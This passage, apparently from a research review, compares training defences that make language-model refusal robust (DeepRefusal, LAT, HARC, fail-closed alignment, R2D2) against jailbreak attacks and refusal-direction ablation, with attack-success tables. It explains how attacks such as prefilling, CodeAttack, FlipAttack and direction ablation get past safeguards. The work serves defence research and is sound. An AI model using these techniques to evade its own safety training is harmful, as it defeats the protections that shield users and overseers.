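| PAIR | 62.4 / 23.9 / 17.0 | 85.5 / 72.3 / 37.7 | 68.6 / 56.6 / 40.3 | 84.2 / 81.1 / 73.6 |
| GPTFuzz | 6.3 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 81.8 / 58.5 / 46.5 | 15.7 / 6.9 / 7.5 | 54.7 / 52.2 / 34.0 |
| Adaptive Attack | 91.8 / 88.1 / 13.8 | 94.3 / 96.9 / 26.4 | 24.5 / 3.8 / 0.0 | 88.7 / 85.5 / 79.2 |

Yu and colleagues had reported that ReFAT cut PAIR's success rate on Mistral from 69.7% to 21.8%. The two groups used different judges and requests, and Yi and colleagues may not have tuned ReFAT as well as its inventors did. In Qwen2, which Yu and colleagues did not test, ReFAT made almost no difference to any of the four attacks.

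"Adaptive Attack" is a published method that combines a prompt template with a random search over tokens, so the name does not show that Yi and colleagues repeated the search against each defended model.

LATPC also trains on harmful requests with part of the refusal signal removed. Yi and colleagues pair harmful with harmless requests, subtract their activations, and apply a mask that keeps only the coordinates where the difference varies least across pairs. If the average difference is (3, 0.1, −2, 4) and the variances are (1, 0.01, 5, 0.3), keeping the two coordinates with the lowest variance gives (0, 0.1, 0, 4). The result is still a single vector, so the mask changes the direction that training perturbs but doesn't add more directions. The mask can also keep coordinates that contribute little to the difference, like the second one here, because a coordinate that is always near zero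 has low variance. Yi and colleagues conclude that safety features occupy particular coordinates, but robustness kept improving until the mask kept about 80% of all coordinates.

The second part of LATPC operates while the model runs. A linear classifier estimates the probability that a request merely looks harmful. If this exceeds a threshold P₀, the method moves the activation to the threshold:

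x′ = x + w(logit(P₀) − wᵀx − b) / ‖w‖²

where w and b are the classifier's weights, and logit is the inverse of σ. This is a reset along one direction, meant to reduce over-refusal. It cut the refusal of harmless OR-Bench questions from 52.3% to 36.2% in Llama-3 and from 83.1% to 45.0% in Mistral.

The reset also accounts for most of LATPC's success against Adaptive Attack in Llama-3, where it cut the attack's success rate from 67.9% to 13.8%. In Mistral, it raised the rate from 10.7% to 26.4%. It is unclear why moving activations towards harmless ones should block an attack. If the search for attack prompts ran on a model without the reset, adding the reset may simply have disrupted those prompts.

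The improvement in Llama-3 did not carry over to another set of requests either. On AdvBench, Adaptive Attack succeeded 63% of the time against the same LATPC model, 65% against ReFAT and 76% against the undefended model.

### Combining ablation with harmful openings

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates the effects of ablation from those of other training. It presents DeepRefusal, which computes one refusal direction before training and keeps it fixed. During training, DeepRefusal selects each layer with probability one half, and each token within a selected layer with probability one half. At any step, it removes the refusal component from about a quarter of the layer and token combinations, and the model has to refuse using what remains.

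The training also includes harmful requests followed by the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, from which the model has to change course. This resembles a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B with each component alone and with both. The table gives attack success rates.

| Training | GCG | CodeAttack | Prefilling | Refusal direction ablated |
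|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 62.0 | 58.8 | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| With harmful openings | 50.0 | 46.7 | 3.0 | 77.7 |
| With random ablation | 50.0 | 5.2 | 83.7 | 0.0 |
| With both | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task, which neither part of the training simulates. Random ablation alone nearly eliminated the attack's success, which is good evidence that training along one direction can protect against an attack of another kind. However, it didn't protect against prefilling, and both parts of the training were needed to stop GCG. GCG suffixes may work partly by suppressing the refusal component and partly by producing an agreeable opening, in which case a model that can withstand only one of these would still fail. The GCG result comes from only 100 requests, but repeating the attack with three random seeds gave a similar average success rate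 of 3%.

DeepRefusal also reduced CodeAttack's success rate to zero in Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B. In Mistral 7B, it lowered the rate only from 86.5% to 73.5%, and refusal training alone lowered it to 77.5%. Perturbing one direction during training was therefore enough to protect three of the four models from CodeAttack. Mistral began with the weakest safety training of the four, since it answered 36.7% of plain harmful requests, so it may have had less of a second mechanism for the training to strengthen.

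Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the refusal direction during training, as ReFAT does. Ablation then succeeded 75.8% of the time in Llama-3, compared with 0.2% when the direction was kept fixed. They found that the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed the usual tests of whether a direction can induce and remove refusal. Yu and colleagues got good results with recomputation, so the quality of each estimate may matter more than how recent it is.

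To test for protection beyond the trained direction, Xie and colleagues ablated other refusal directions, constructed with the methods of Wollschläger and colleagues. Ablating a direction orthogonal to the usual one disabled refusal for 90.6% of requests in the original Llama-3 and for none after DeepRefusal training. For a representationally independent direction, the rate fell from 46.8% to zero. Xie and colleagues do not state which model they used to compute these directions. If they used the original model, the test was easier to pass, because training may have changed the model's refusal directions.

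### Training on perturbations in many directions

LAT searches over all directions, but it did little to protect Llama-3 from ablation of the refusal direction. In Yu and colleagues' test, the attack succeeded 45.0% of the time against the LAT-trained model and 53.3% against the original. Xie and colleagues measured 91.0% and 92.5%, respectively. LAT's limit on the length of perturbations may explain this, since removing the whole refusal component at every layer is a larger change than LAT allows at the layers it perturbs.

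LAT protected against some other attacks. In Xie and colleagues' test, it stopped prefilling attacks completely and cut GCG's success rate to 2%, but CodeAttack still succeeded 49.2% of the time. Yi and colleagues found that targeted LAT reduced Adaptive Attack's success rate from 91.8% to 12.9% on HarmBench, but only from 76% to 67% on AdvBench. The original, untargeted LAT left it at 85.5% and 77%. The search objective thus affects the outcome, even when the permitted directions are the same.

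In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that targeted LAT and ReFAT are both too narrow because each training step uses a single perturbation. They instead optimise a set of vectors together. For each vector, they compute the average change it causes at a deeper layer over many harmful requests. They then make these average changes the columns of a matrix and maximise its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). Two changes of length 3 give a nuclear norm of about 4.2 if they point the same way and 6 if they are perpendicular. This favours changes that are large, consistent across requests and different from one another. The model then learns to refuse under all of these perturbations.

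LAT uses only one perturbation per training step, but it searches for a new one each time and may find different directions for different requests. The stronger objection to targeted LAT is that it always aims for the same kind of answer. Chen and colleagues address this by dropping the harmful target, and measure the variety of the resulting answers by grouping them by meaning. However, more varied answers do not necessarily mean that the perturbations resemble those of real attacks.

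Random perturbations cover all directions without any search. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) added random vectors to one layer at a time while models answered 100 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 96% of the requests harmfully for at least one choice of layer, and 41% when the vectors were added at the most vulnerable layer. Using the gradient of a harmful answer instead of a random vector raised the 41% to 82%, which fits the earlier point that random directions greatly understate the worst case.

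Gu and colleagues rescale each vector to the same mean and standard deviation as the activation, which gives it the same length, although they describe the shifts as small. Their 96% success rate counts a request as a success if any of 32 attempts, one per layer, succeeds. If each attempt succeeded independently 5% of the time, at least one would succeed for 81% of requests. Their automatic judge agreed with human labels on only 79% of a sample, so it may have misclassified some of the successes.

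The paper's defence, layer-wise adversarial patch training, adds random vectors at the layers where an attack had worked and trains the model to give its original safe answer. After 20 training steps, the method averages the new weights with the old ones to preserve general ability. The attack's success rate at the most vulnerable layer fell from 60% to 28% in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and from 36% to 13% in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but only from 35% to 30% in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The trained weights made up only 10% of the average in that last model, compared with 50% in the other two.

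These figures come from held-out examples of the same kind of random perturbation. Gu and colleagues also tested plain harmful requests, and the results varied as widely. On one set, harmful answers fell from 62.8% to 15.7% in the Qwen model and from 37.1% to 33.4% in Llama 3.1. Neither test includes jailbreak prompts, so the experiments don't show whether training on random directions helps against an attacker who chooses the direction.

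### Vectors taken from other models

A model can appear robust to ablation because the attacker removes the wrong direction. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, examined this in three versions of Llama-2 7B: the original chat model, one trained with latent adversarial training (LAT) at the fourth layer, and one trained with perturbed embeddings. They attacked each version with its own difference-in-means vector, and also tried the original and LAT models' vectors on the other versions.

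The LAT model was more robust to the original model's vector, although Abbas and colleagues do not consider the improvement definitive. Against their own vectors, the LAT model refused 16.9% of 520 harmful requests, the original model 20.4% and the embedding-trained model 38.1%. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT made the model more vulnerable to its own vector, but the 95% confidence intervals for the LAT and original models overlap, so it is safer to say that LAT did not help. It clearly did worse than embedding training. The LAT model's vector was also the most effective against all three models.

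They had expected LAT to spread the refusal signal over more directions. To check, they decomposed the differences between activations on harmful and harmless requests into perpendicular components. The first two components explained 54% and 20% of the variance in the LAT model, 49% and 5% in the original, and 44% and 5% in the embedding-trained model. Training against perturbations from the whole space had concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in fewer directions, which may be why a single vector estimated from the LAT model works so well.

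A defence can therefore pass a test that uses vectors from the original model by rotating the refusal direction. If the new direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the old one, ablating the old direction removes only a quarter of the component along the new one, and the model may still refuse. But refusal still depends on a single direction, and an attacker who estimates that direction from the trained model can remove the whole component.

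The gap can be large, as in Xie and colleagues' results for Llama-2 7B. The table gives the success rate of ablation with a direction from the original model and with one from the trained model.

| Training | Original model's direction | Trained model's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Refusal training | 20.7 | 73.3 |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | 16.3 | 80.6 |
| Circuit breakers | 7.9 | 66.0 |
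| DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 36.9 |

Refusal training perturbs no activations, yet it produces one of the largest gaps, so ordinary fine-tuning can rotate the direction. DeepRefusal gives the best protection in both columns, but more than a third of requests still succeed when the attacker uses the model's own vector. Xie and colleagues tested CAT only with the borrowed vector, and 0.6% of requests succeeded. Judging by the other rows, that result is a poor guide to how well CAT would resist an attack with its own vector.

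Testing a trained model only with its own refusal direction can also overstate its robustness. In Llama-3 8B with circuit breakers, attacks that ablated this direction succeeded 1.2% of the time, while attacks that ablated the original model's direction succeeded 48.0% of the time. The training had probably made difference-in-means a poor estimator of the refusal direction, while the original direction still controlled refusal. A claim that training protects against a wide range of perturbations needs both tests, and preferably a third using a direction optimised against the trained model.

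Unlike the other methods in the table, circuit breakers train the model to make its activations on harmful content perpendicular to those of the original model. This can disrupt a harmful answer without producing a refusal. Yi and colleagues left the method's attack results out of their comparison because so many of its answers were repetitive or meaningless. Xie and colleagues report that it nearly halved Llama-3's accuracy on grade-school mathematics, to 42.84%. Their mathematics and general-knowledge scores for Mistral with circuit breakers are identical to those for Llama-3, so one pair is probably a copying error.

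### When harm recognition returns too late

Methods that remove a refusal direction rely on the model recognising harm in some other way. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied when this recognition occurs. Like Zhao and colleagues, they took a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the chat template. They then computed a second pair from the first 32 tokens of the answer. In this pair, the harmfulness direction is the average difference between harmful and harmless answers, and the refusal direction is the difference between refusals and harmful answers.

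In Llama 3.1 8B, directions for the same concept stayed aligned between prompt and answer, while the harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular in late layers. In successful attacks, role-play templates suppressed refusal but left harmfulness active, PAIR did the reverse, and CodeAttack suppressed both.

Once the model had begun a harmful answer to a role-play or PAIR prompt, both signals returned strongly, but the model continued the answer. Chua and colleagues measured each type of prompt at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the return look stronger than an average would. The result still agrees with He and colleagues' finding that a model's refusal signals can change during an answer.

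Their method, HARC, trains the model so that both directions are active on harmful requests. For a harmful request, the loss at the prompt is

L = max(0, m − p₁) + max(0, m − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the cosines between the activations and the harmfulness and refusal directions, and m is the level they should reach. For a harmless request, the loss penalises any positive cosine. The same terms apply to the answer, and further terms reward refusals of harmful requests and keep answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

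Chua and colleagues call this "coupling", but each term in the loss depends on only one direction. If m is 0.5, the harmfulness cosine is 0.6 and the refusal cosine is 0.1, the loss pushes the refusal cosine up, and would do so equally if the harmfulness cosine were zero. Any link between the two cosines must arise indirectly, through training that raises both on the same requests. After training, the two directions were much better aligned in the trained layers.

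The table compares HARC with refusal training on the same data and with circuit breakers. Each cell gives the result for Llama 3.1 8B, then for Qwen 2.5 7B. The last column is the refusal rate on harmless XSTest questions.

| Training | PAIR | Persuasive rewording | DeepInception | CodeAttack | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 / 74.8 | 65.5 / 72.8 | 24.5 / 63.7 | 35.0 / 41.7 | 10.9 / 9.1 |
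| Refusal training | 4.7 / 15.7 | 3.7 / 27.5 | 9.0 / 9.0 | 45.5 / 50.5 | 23.9 / 33.9 |
| Circuit breakers | 11.7 / 51.5 | 3.5 / 48.3 | 5.2 / 64.7 | 27.7 / 39.2 | 11.3 / 5.7 |
| HARC | 6.0 / 14.0 | 1.0 / 4.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 29.0 / 34.0 | 3.5 / 2.6 |

Refusal training alone achieved about four fifths of HARC's average reduction in attack success in Llama and three quarters in Qwen. The two methods differed more in over-refusal, but much of that difference could come from HARC's extra term for harmless answers, which the refusal-trained models lacked. Versions of HARC trained only at the prompt or only in the answer reduced average attack success about as much as the version trained at both positions. Using both positions mainly lowered over-refusal.

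CodeAttack comes closest to a failure outside the subspace. Its activations are nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness and refusal directions at the prompt, and after training they remained among those of harmless requests. Chua and colleagues attribute this to a weak training signal, claiming that the gradient of the loss shrinks as the activation's component along a direction shrinks. For a cosine, the opposite holds. The length of its gradient is

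√(1 − p²) / ‖x‖

which is largest when the cosine p is zero. The likelier cause is that the harmful training requests contained no code attacks, and what the model learned from them did not carry over to activations so unlike theirs. Chua and colleagues suggest including disguised requests when computing the directions.

Chua and colleagues tested HARC only against attacks fixed in advance, none designed with knowledge of it. Fine-tuning the model on about 160 harmful examples undid the protection. In Llama 3.1 70B, HARC cut CodeAttack's success rate from 68.8% to 24.2% and the other three attacks' rates to below 1%, so the weakness to CodeAttack persists at a larger scale. DeepRefusal perturbs fewer directions than HARC trains, yet it stopped CodeAttack almost completely in three of the four models tested. The two groups used different models and judges, but the contrast suggests that training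 a model to refuse without its usual signal can generalise further than strengthening that signal.

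## Does spreading refusal over more directions make it robust?

Training a model to refuse even when many directions are removed makes it robust to most known jailbreak prompts and to the ablation of single directions. The number of directions may not be the reason. Latent adversarial training (LAT) protects almost as well against jailbreak prompts without building extra refusal directions. Also, one model that fully resists ablation still gives harmful answers to a fifth of the prompts from one attack.

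### Why refusal is concentrated

Refusal may depend on only a few directions because the refusals in training data begin in similar ways. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets developed this explanation and tested it on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model.

When a model learns from an example refusal, the loss on the first token pushes the final-layer activation in the direction

w(r) − [p(1)·w(1) + p(2)·w(2) + …]

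Here r is the first token of the refusal, w(k) is the output vector of token k, and p(k) is the probability the model currently gives token k. An activation that points along w(k) makes token k more likely. If almost every refusal starts with "I", almost every example pushes the activation along the same vector.

Labunets measured this concentration with the stable rank, which compares the singular values s₁, s₂ and so on of a matrix with the largest of them, s₁:

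stable rank = (s₁² + s₂² + …) / s₁²

The targets form a matrix with one row per refusal and one column per token in the vocabulary, and a 1 marks the token that opens each refusal. The squared singular values of this matrix are simply the counts of each opening, so

stable rank = 1 / (share of the most common opening)

If 90% of refusals open the same way, the stable rank is 1.1. If ten openings are equally common, it is 10. Rare openings add little, so if half the refusals open with "I" and the rest all open differently from one another, the stable rank is still 2.

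The activations need not follow the targets, so Labunets measured how they move. Using seven sets of 60 prompts, Labunets took one small training step on one example at a time, recorded the shift in the activation, and restored the weights. At layer 7, training on a refusal moved activations towards the refusal direction on average, while training on harmful answers or random English words moved them away from it. The shifts had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, close to those of the harmful-prompt activations after subtracting the harmless average.

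The main direction of the shifts only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average cosine of 0.56, so about two thirds of its squared length lay elsewhere. Labunets also took these measurements on a finished model. A model that already has a refusal direction would probably use it whenever training makes a refusal more likely, so the shifts cannot show that similar openings created the direction.

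Variety in the opening words also has to reach the middle layers, where ablation works best. Labunets proved that if the gradients of all examples pass back through the same matrix, their stable rank can change by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. This bound is too loose to be very useful, because a matrix fitted to the real gradients had κ = 15.4, which allows the stable rank to rise or fall by a factor of 238. The measured change was much smaller and always upwards. When Labunets paired 80 fixed prompts with between 1 and 16 openings, the stable rank of the gradients was 1.9 to 2.5 times as high at layer 7 as at the last layer.

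### Do varied openings protect refusal?

Labunets first compared sets of refused requests without changing the model. In sets with more varied openings, the activations had a higher stable rank and ablating the refusal direction had a smaller effect. But the sets contained different requests, which could also explain these differences.

Labunets fine-tuned separate copies of a model on the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, paired with refusals that used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common openings. Labunets then ablated the refusal direction in each copy at the first checkpoint where it refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the stable rank was higher and ablation removed fewer refusals.

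For 8 and 16 openings, Labunets also repeated the ablation throughout training. Ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16. The difference is seven refusals on 40 questions, so the size of the benefit from more openings is uncertain. In both runs, ablation became less effective as training continued past its peak effect, so the length of training may matter as well as the variety of openings.

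A higher stable rank does not by itself mean that a model can still refuse after one direction is ablated. Suppose two refused requests differ from the harmless average by (3, 4) and (3, −4), and the model refuses whenever the first coordinate is above 2. The stable rank of these two vectors is 1.56, compared with 1 if both were (3, 0). In both cases, the difference-in-means vector is (3, 0), and ablating it removes refusal completely.

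The attack in these experiments removed a single vector, which Labunets estimated from the same prompts used to test it. Reusing the prompts helps the attacker, who is nevertheless limited to one vector. If varied openings spread refusal over three directions, an attacker without that limit might remove all three. Labunets left attacks on several directions for later work and considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence. The experiments also do not test whether varied openings protect against jailbreak prompts.

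### Fail-closed alignment

Coalson and Hong force a model to develop new ways of refusing by taking away the ones it already has. They call the method fail-closed alignment, after security systems that deny access when a component breaks. It runs for ten rounds, each with three steps:

1. Find a refusal direction in the current model. The search starts from the difference-in-means vector and improves it with the gradient method of Wollschläger and colleagues.
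2. Add the direction to those from earlier rounds.
3. Train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests while ablating the span of all these directions, at all layers and tokens.

During the third step, the model also trains on 4,700 harmless prompts with its activations left intact. The full loss is

L = L(refusal, with all directions found so far removed) + λ·L(change on harmless prompts)

The second term penalises differences between the new model's output probabilities and the original's. The harmless prompts include 200 from XSTest. After training, the model runs without ablation.

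DeepRefusal and ReFAT remove only one direction at a time, so a model could learn to switch between a few directions, using one when another is removed. Fail-closed alignment prevents this by keeping the earlier directions removed.

Coalson and Hong also have each model write its own training answers, because answers from elsewhere might teach it a new style instead of a new way to refuse. On Gemma 2 2B, this lowered attack success by 47% relative to training on ready-made answers.

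### How well the method works against prompts

Coalson and Hong tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters against six attacks. They reran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR against each defended model. The other three attacks, human-written templates, persuasive rewording and FlipAttack (which reverses the order of the words), do not adapt to the target. The table shows averages over the five models. The "strongest attack" column averages the highest attack success rate (ASR) on each model, which is closer to what an attacker with a choice of methods would achieve. MT-Bench scores conversation quality out of 10.

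| Defence | Mean ASR | Strongest attack | XSTest answered | Alpaca answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 62.7% | 92.4% | 98.4% | 6.6 |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | 11.1% | 30.1% | 58.8% | 96.8% | 4.9 |
| Continuous adversarial training (CAT) | 4.5% | 17.7% | 46.4% | 94.7% | 5.6 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 12.2% | 59.6% | 94.2% | 5.8 |
| LAT | 2.1% | 9.3% | 61.2% | 94.0% | 5.9 |
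| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 97.5% | 6.3 |

Fail-closed alignment had the lowest ASR, but its lead over LAT was not statistically significant (p = 0.051 after correction for multiple comparisons). The significance test resampled the prompts but not the attacks, and the choice of attacks matters more because it can reverse the ranking of the two methods. Without PAIR, fail-closed alignment would average 1.5% and LAT 0.6%. Without FlipAttack, they would average 1.0% and 2.5%.

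The advantage on harmless prompts is larger. Models with fail-closed alignment answered an average of 88.5% of harmless prompts across XSTest and Alpaca, compared with 77.6% for LAT. The XSTest result needs some caution, because Coalson and Hong tested on only 50 questions and had trained on 200 others from the same set. A defence trained without XSTest questions would be at a disadvantage.

The same pattern appeared in Granite 4.1 8B, a newer model. Fail-closed alignment cut the mean ASR from 46.0% to 1.9%, and DeepRefusal cut it to 0.7%. But the DeepRefusal model answered only 38% of the XSTest questions, while the fail-closed model answered all of them.

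Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of the comparison because they could not reliably reproduce its published results. Yi and colleagues had also found it weaker than its inventors reported.

Repeated attempts raise attack success rates. Coalson and Hong resubmitted each request with random changes to its spelling and capitalisation, up to 7,200 times. At least one attempt succeeded for 14% of requests to Llama-2 7B with fail-closed alignment, compared with 98% without a defence. For Gemma 2 2B, the rates were 12% with fail-closed alignment and 82% without a defence. DeepRefusal did slightly better on that model, at 8%.

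Tests with encoded requests provide little evidence about how the method handles ciphers. Two standard encodings succeeded at most 1.5% of the time against the undefended models, so the defence could barely lower the success rate.

The method also works with low-rank weight updates. Coalson and Hong retrained Llama-3 8B and Gemma 2 9B using LoRA at rank 128, which adjusts about 5% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. Attack success rates stayed within about 0.6 percentage points of those with full fine-tuning, and the models answered slightly more harmless prompts. A low-rank update can therefore produce refusal that survives the removal of many directions. However, rank 128 is far larger than ROSI's rank-one edit, and the comparison used only four of the six attacks. It omitted FlipAttack, which worked best against the fully fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B.

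### What keeps the model refusing?

The best evidence that the method creates redundancy is still the ablation test on Llama-3 8B. With all ten training directions removed, attacks succeeded only 1% of the time, compared with 97% for the version trained with one direction removed at a time.

Coalson and Hong measured how jailbreak prompts affect these directions in the trained Llama-3. The first five had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.08 with the activations on plain harmful requests, and at most 0.03 on harmless ones. GCG lowered the five similarities by 10% to 15%. AutoDAN and PAIR lowered the first two by 53% to 58%, roughly to the level of harmless prompts, and the other three by 25% to 45%. They conclude that the model refuses because no attack suppresses all the directions at once.

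The remaining activity may help, but the ablation result shows that it is not necessary, at least for plain requests. A more informative experiment would remove all ten directions while running the model on jailbreak prompts. If attack success stayed near zero, the robustness would have to come from another part of the model.

The ten directions may also be less distinct than their number suggests. Coalson and Hong accept a new unit vector if the part of it outside the span of the earlier directions is longer than 0.00001, so a vector that is almost entirely a combination of earlier directions would pass. This could help explain why directions six to ten are barely active, since the activity measurements exclude the part of each direction that overlaps with earlier ones.

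The maximum number of useful directions may be much smaller than ten. When Coalson and Hong added each direction separately to activations on harmless prompts, only two or three per model reduced compliance below 10%. Attack success on Gemma 2 2B also stopped falling after about seven rounds. But more rounds could still have strengthened mechanisms that the search for directions does not find.

A comparison on Gemma 2 2B makes it harder to attribute robustness against prompts to redundancy. The version trained with only the newest direction removed had about five times the attack success rate of the full method, which implies a rate between 6% and 9%, compared with 54.8% for the undefended model on the same four attacks. Training with one direction removed at a time therefore achieved most of the reduction, even though the same kind of training in Llama-3 left refusal almost completely dependent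 on ten directions that could be removed together.

### New directions in the trained models

An attacker with the weights would not use the directions from training, so Coalson and Hong also estimated new directions on the trained models. The table gives the percentage success rates of attacks, first for ablating the difference-in-means direction and then for ablating a gradient-optimised direction. Before training, these rates were between 44% and 93%.

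| Defence | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training with harmful openings | 1.0 / 6.5 | 2.0 / 16.0 | 1.5 / 4.5 | 42.5 / 22.5 |
| CAT | 0.0 / 3.5 | 0.0 / 13.5 | 0.5 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 25.0 |
| DeepRefusal | 1.0 / 2.5 | 16.0 / 37.5 | 0.0 / 22.0 | 9.0 / 6.5 |
| LAT | 7.0 / 3.0 | 51.5 / 23.5 | 56.5 / 37.0 | 0.0 / 0.5 |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.5 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 17.0 | 0.0 / 1.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

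Fail-closed alignment did best on average, but removing one newly optimised direction from Llama-3 still led to harmful answers to 17% of requests, compared with only 1% when all ten training directions were removed. The new direction probably lies partly outside the span of the ten, because removing the ten would otherwise have removed it too. The training still protected well beyond the subspace it used, since removing the optimised direction had led to harmful answers to 93% of requests before training.

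These tests removed only one new direction at a time. An attacker could keep searching for directions and remove them together, much as Coalson and Hong did during training. The results do not show how many removals the trained models would withstand.

CAT's resistance was not merely a result of the refusal direction having moved. Xie and colleagues had left that possibility open because they tested CAT only with a vector from the original model. Ablating the trained model's own difference-in-means direction succeeded at most 0.5% of the time in all four models, although ablating the optimised direction succeeded more often. CAT does not involve searching for refusal directions, so this kind of protection does not require an explicit search.

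Resistance to ablation also does not guarantee resistance to prompt attacks, or vice versa. In Gemma 2 2B with LAT, ablating the difference-in-means direction succeeded 56.5% of the time, while the six prompt attacks succeeded 3.3% of the time on average. In Gemma 2 9B with fail-closed alignment, ablation never succeeded, but FlipAttack did 21.5% of the time. DeepRefusal and LAT both reduced FlipAttack's success rate to zero on Gemma 2 9B.

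FlipAttack may succeed because it acts outside the refusal subspace, or because it suppresses several refusal directions at once, which ablating one at a time would not reproduce. Coalson and Hong suggest that Gemma 2 9B is better than smaller models at decoding the reversed text. That would not explain why the larger Qwen 2.5 14B gave harmful answers only 3% of the time.

In another version of Gemma 2 9B, which had refusal training with harmful openings, FlipAttack still succeeded 82% of the time and lowered activity along the refusal direction by 96.4%. When Coalson and Hong restored that activity while the model generated its answers, attack success fell to zero. Adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%. FlipAttack's changes outside the refusal direction were therefore not enough for it to succeed in that model. Repeating the test on the model with fail-closed alignment,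 and restoring all its known refusal directions, would show whether the attacks that still succeed there do so for the same reason.

A model that refuses at the start of an answer may still comply once a harmful answer has begun. When Coalson and Hong wrote the first 5 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer for the model, attack success averaged 49.6% across the five undefended models and 21.7% after fail-closed alignment. Llama-3 8B still gave harmful answers 83.5% to 87.5% of the time, although its refusals had survived the removal of ten directions. DeepRefusal nearly eliminated this weakness in the same model by also training on harmful openings, so spreading refusal over more directions at the prompt does not replace that training.

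Coalson and Hong also looked for redundancy without using directions, by switching off neurons that mattered for answers to harmful requests but not to harmless ones. In three of the four undefended models, this raised attack success to at least 85% with less than an 8% loss of accuracy on general benchmarks. Models with fail-closed alignment lost about 19% before attack success exceeded 85%, so refusal seems to be more entangled with other abilities after the training. However, the test counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so some of the successes may have been useless answers from damaged models.

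### Robustness without more directions

R2D2 trains a model to refuse adversarial prompts instead of removing directions. It keeps a pool of these prompts and updates some of them with GCG at each training step. *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed this process in Mistral 7B over 500 steps and compared it with ordinary supervised fine-tuning of the same model.

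In their main robustness test, they replayed a fixed set of GCG prompts against every checkpoint. They also ran GCG and AutoDAN from scratch at three checkpoints, using 400 harmful behaviours. Three people rated the model's answers to 60 harmless prompts without knowing which checkpoint had produced each answer.

| R2D2 measurement | Step 50 | Step 250 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed GCG succeeds | 0% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
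| Adaptive GCG succeeds | 0% | 41.5% | 61.3% |
| Adaptive AutoDAN succeeds | 0% | 15.8% | 27.0% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 100% | 66.4% | 22.8% |
| Answers fully helpful | 0% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Answers at least partly helpful | 0% | 63.3% | 86.7% |

At step 50, the model blocked every attack because it refused everything. As it began to answer harmless prompts again, attacks also began to succeed. At step 250, replaying old prompts gave an attack success rate of 3.5%, less than a tenth of the rate the adaptive search achieved, so testing with only those prompts would have missed most of the vulnerability.

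With ordinary fine-tuning, the replayed prompts succeeded 57.8% of the time at step 500, so R2D2 still looks more robust on that measure. But Lan and colleagues ran adaptive attacks only against R2D2, so their results don't show how much of its advantage would remain if both models faced them.

### Where the refusal direction moved

Lan and colleagues also asked whether R2D2 spread refusal over more directions. They computed difference-in-means vectors at five token positions and many layers, stacked them in a matrix, and measured its effective rank. Their definition differs from the one used by Pan and colleagues:

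effective rank = exp(−q₁ log q₁ − q₂ log q₂ − …)

where q₁, q₂ and so on are the shares of the matrix's total squared length along its main perpendicular directions. If one direction has 95% and another has 5%, the effective rank is 1.22. The measured value stayed near 1.24 throughout training, with both R2D2 and ordinary fine-tuning, so at least 95% of the total lay along one direction.

This is evidence against a large expansion, but the measure could miss a smaller one. The vectors keep their original lengths, and activations usually grow longer in later layers. If a late layer contributed a vector of length 10 and an early layer contributed a perpendicular one of length 1, the effective rank would be only 1.06, even if both directions controlled refusal. Averaging over prompts also hides any direction that matters for only some kinds of request. Lan and colleagues do not treat the effective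 rank as a count of separate refusal mechanisms.

The most usable refusal direction did move to a different layer. For each checkpoint, Lan and colleagues selected the direction that best controlled refusal-related activity without greatly changing the model's output on harmless prompts. With R2D2, this direction came from layer 23 or 24 up to step 100, and from layer 0 at steps 250 and 500. With ordinary fine-tuning, it had already moved to an early layer by step 50, yet that model was much less robust. The layer of the best direction therefore does not determine robustness either.

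How far the directions rotate does not either. By step 500, the largest angle between the main three-dimensional subspace and its starting position was 43° with R2D2 and 53° with ordinary fine-tuning.

Lan and colleagues then removed the selected direction while the R2D2 model was running. This strengthened refusal, whereas in most chat models it would weaken it. At step 500, removing one direction cut the replayed attacks' success rate from 25.0% to 0.3% and raised the refusal of harmless XSTest prompts from 22.8% to 36.4%. Removing a three-dimensional subspace stopped all the replayed attacks, but the model then refused 96.8% of the harmless prompts, and 3.3% of its answers were fully helpful.

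They take this to mean that a small subspace controls refusal and that the model also needs this subspace to give useful answers. Removing directions at layer 0 might instead damage the model's ability to read the prompt, and a model trained with R2D2 might refuse when it cannot make sense of a request. Optimised suffixes are also sensitive to small changes, so almost any intervention might disrupt replayed ones. Removing random directions at the same layer, and repeating the attacks with the intervention in place, would help to separate these explanations.

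At step 50, removing three directions reduced XSTest refusals from 100% to zero, but every answer in the usefulness test was then empty or nonsensical.

### What one model and 60 prompts can show

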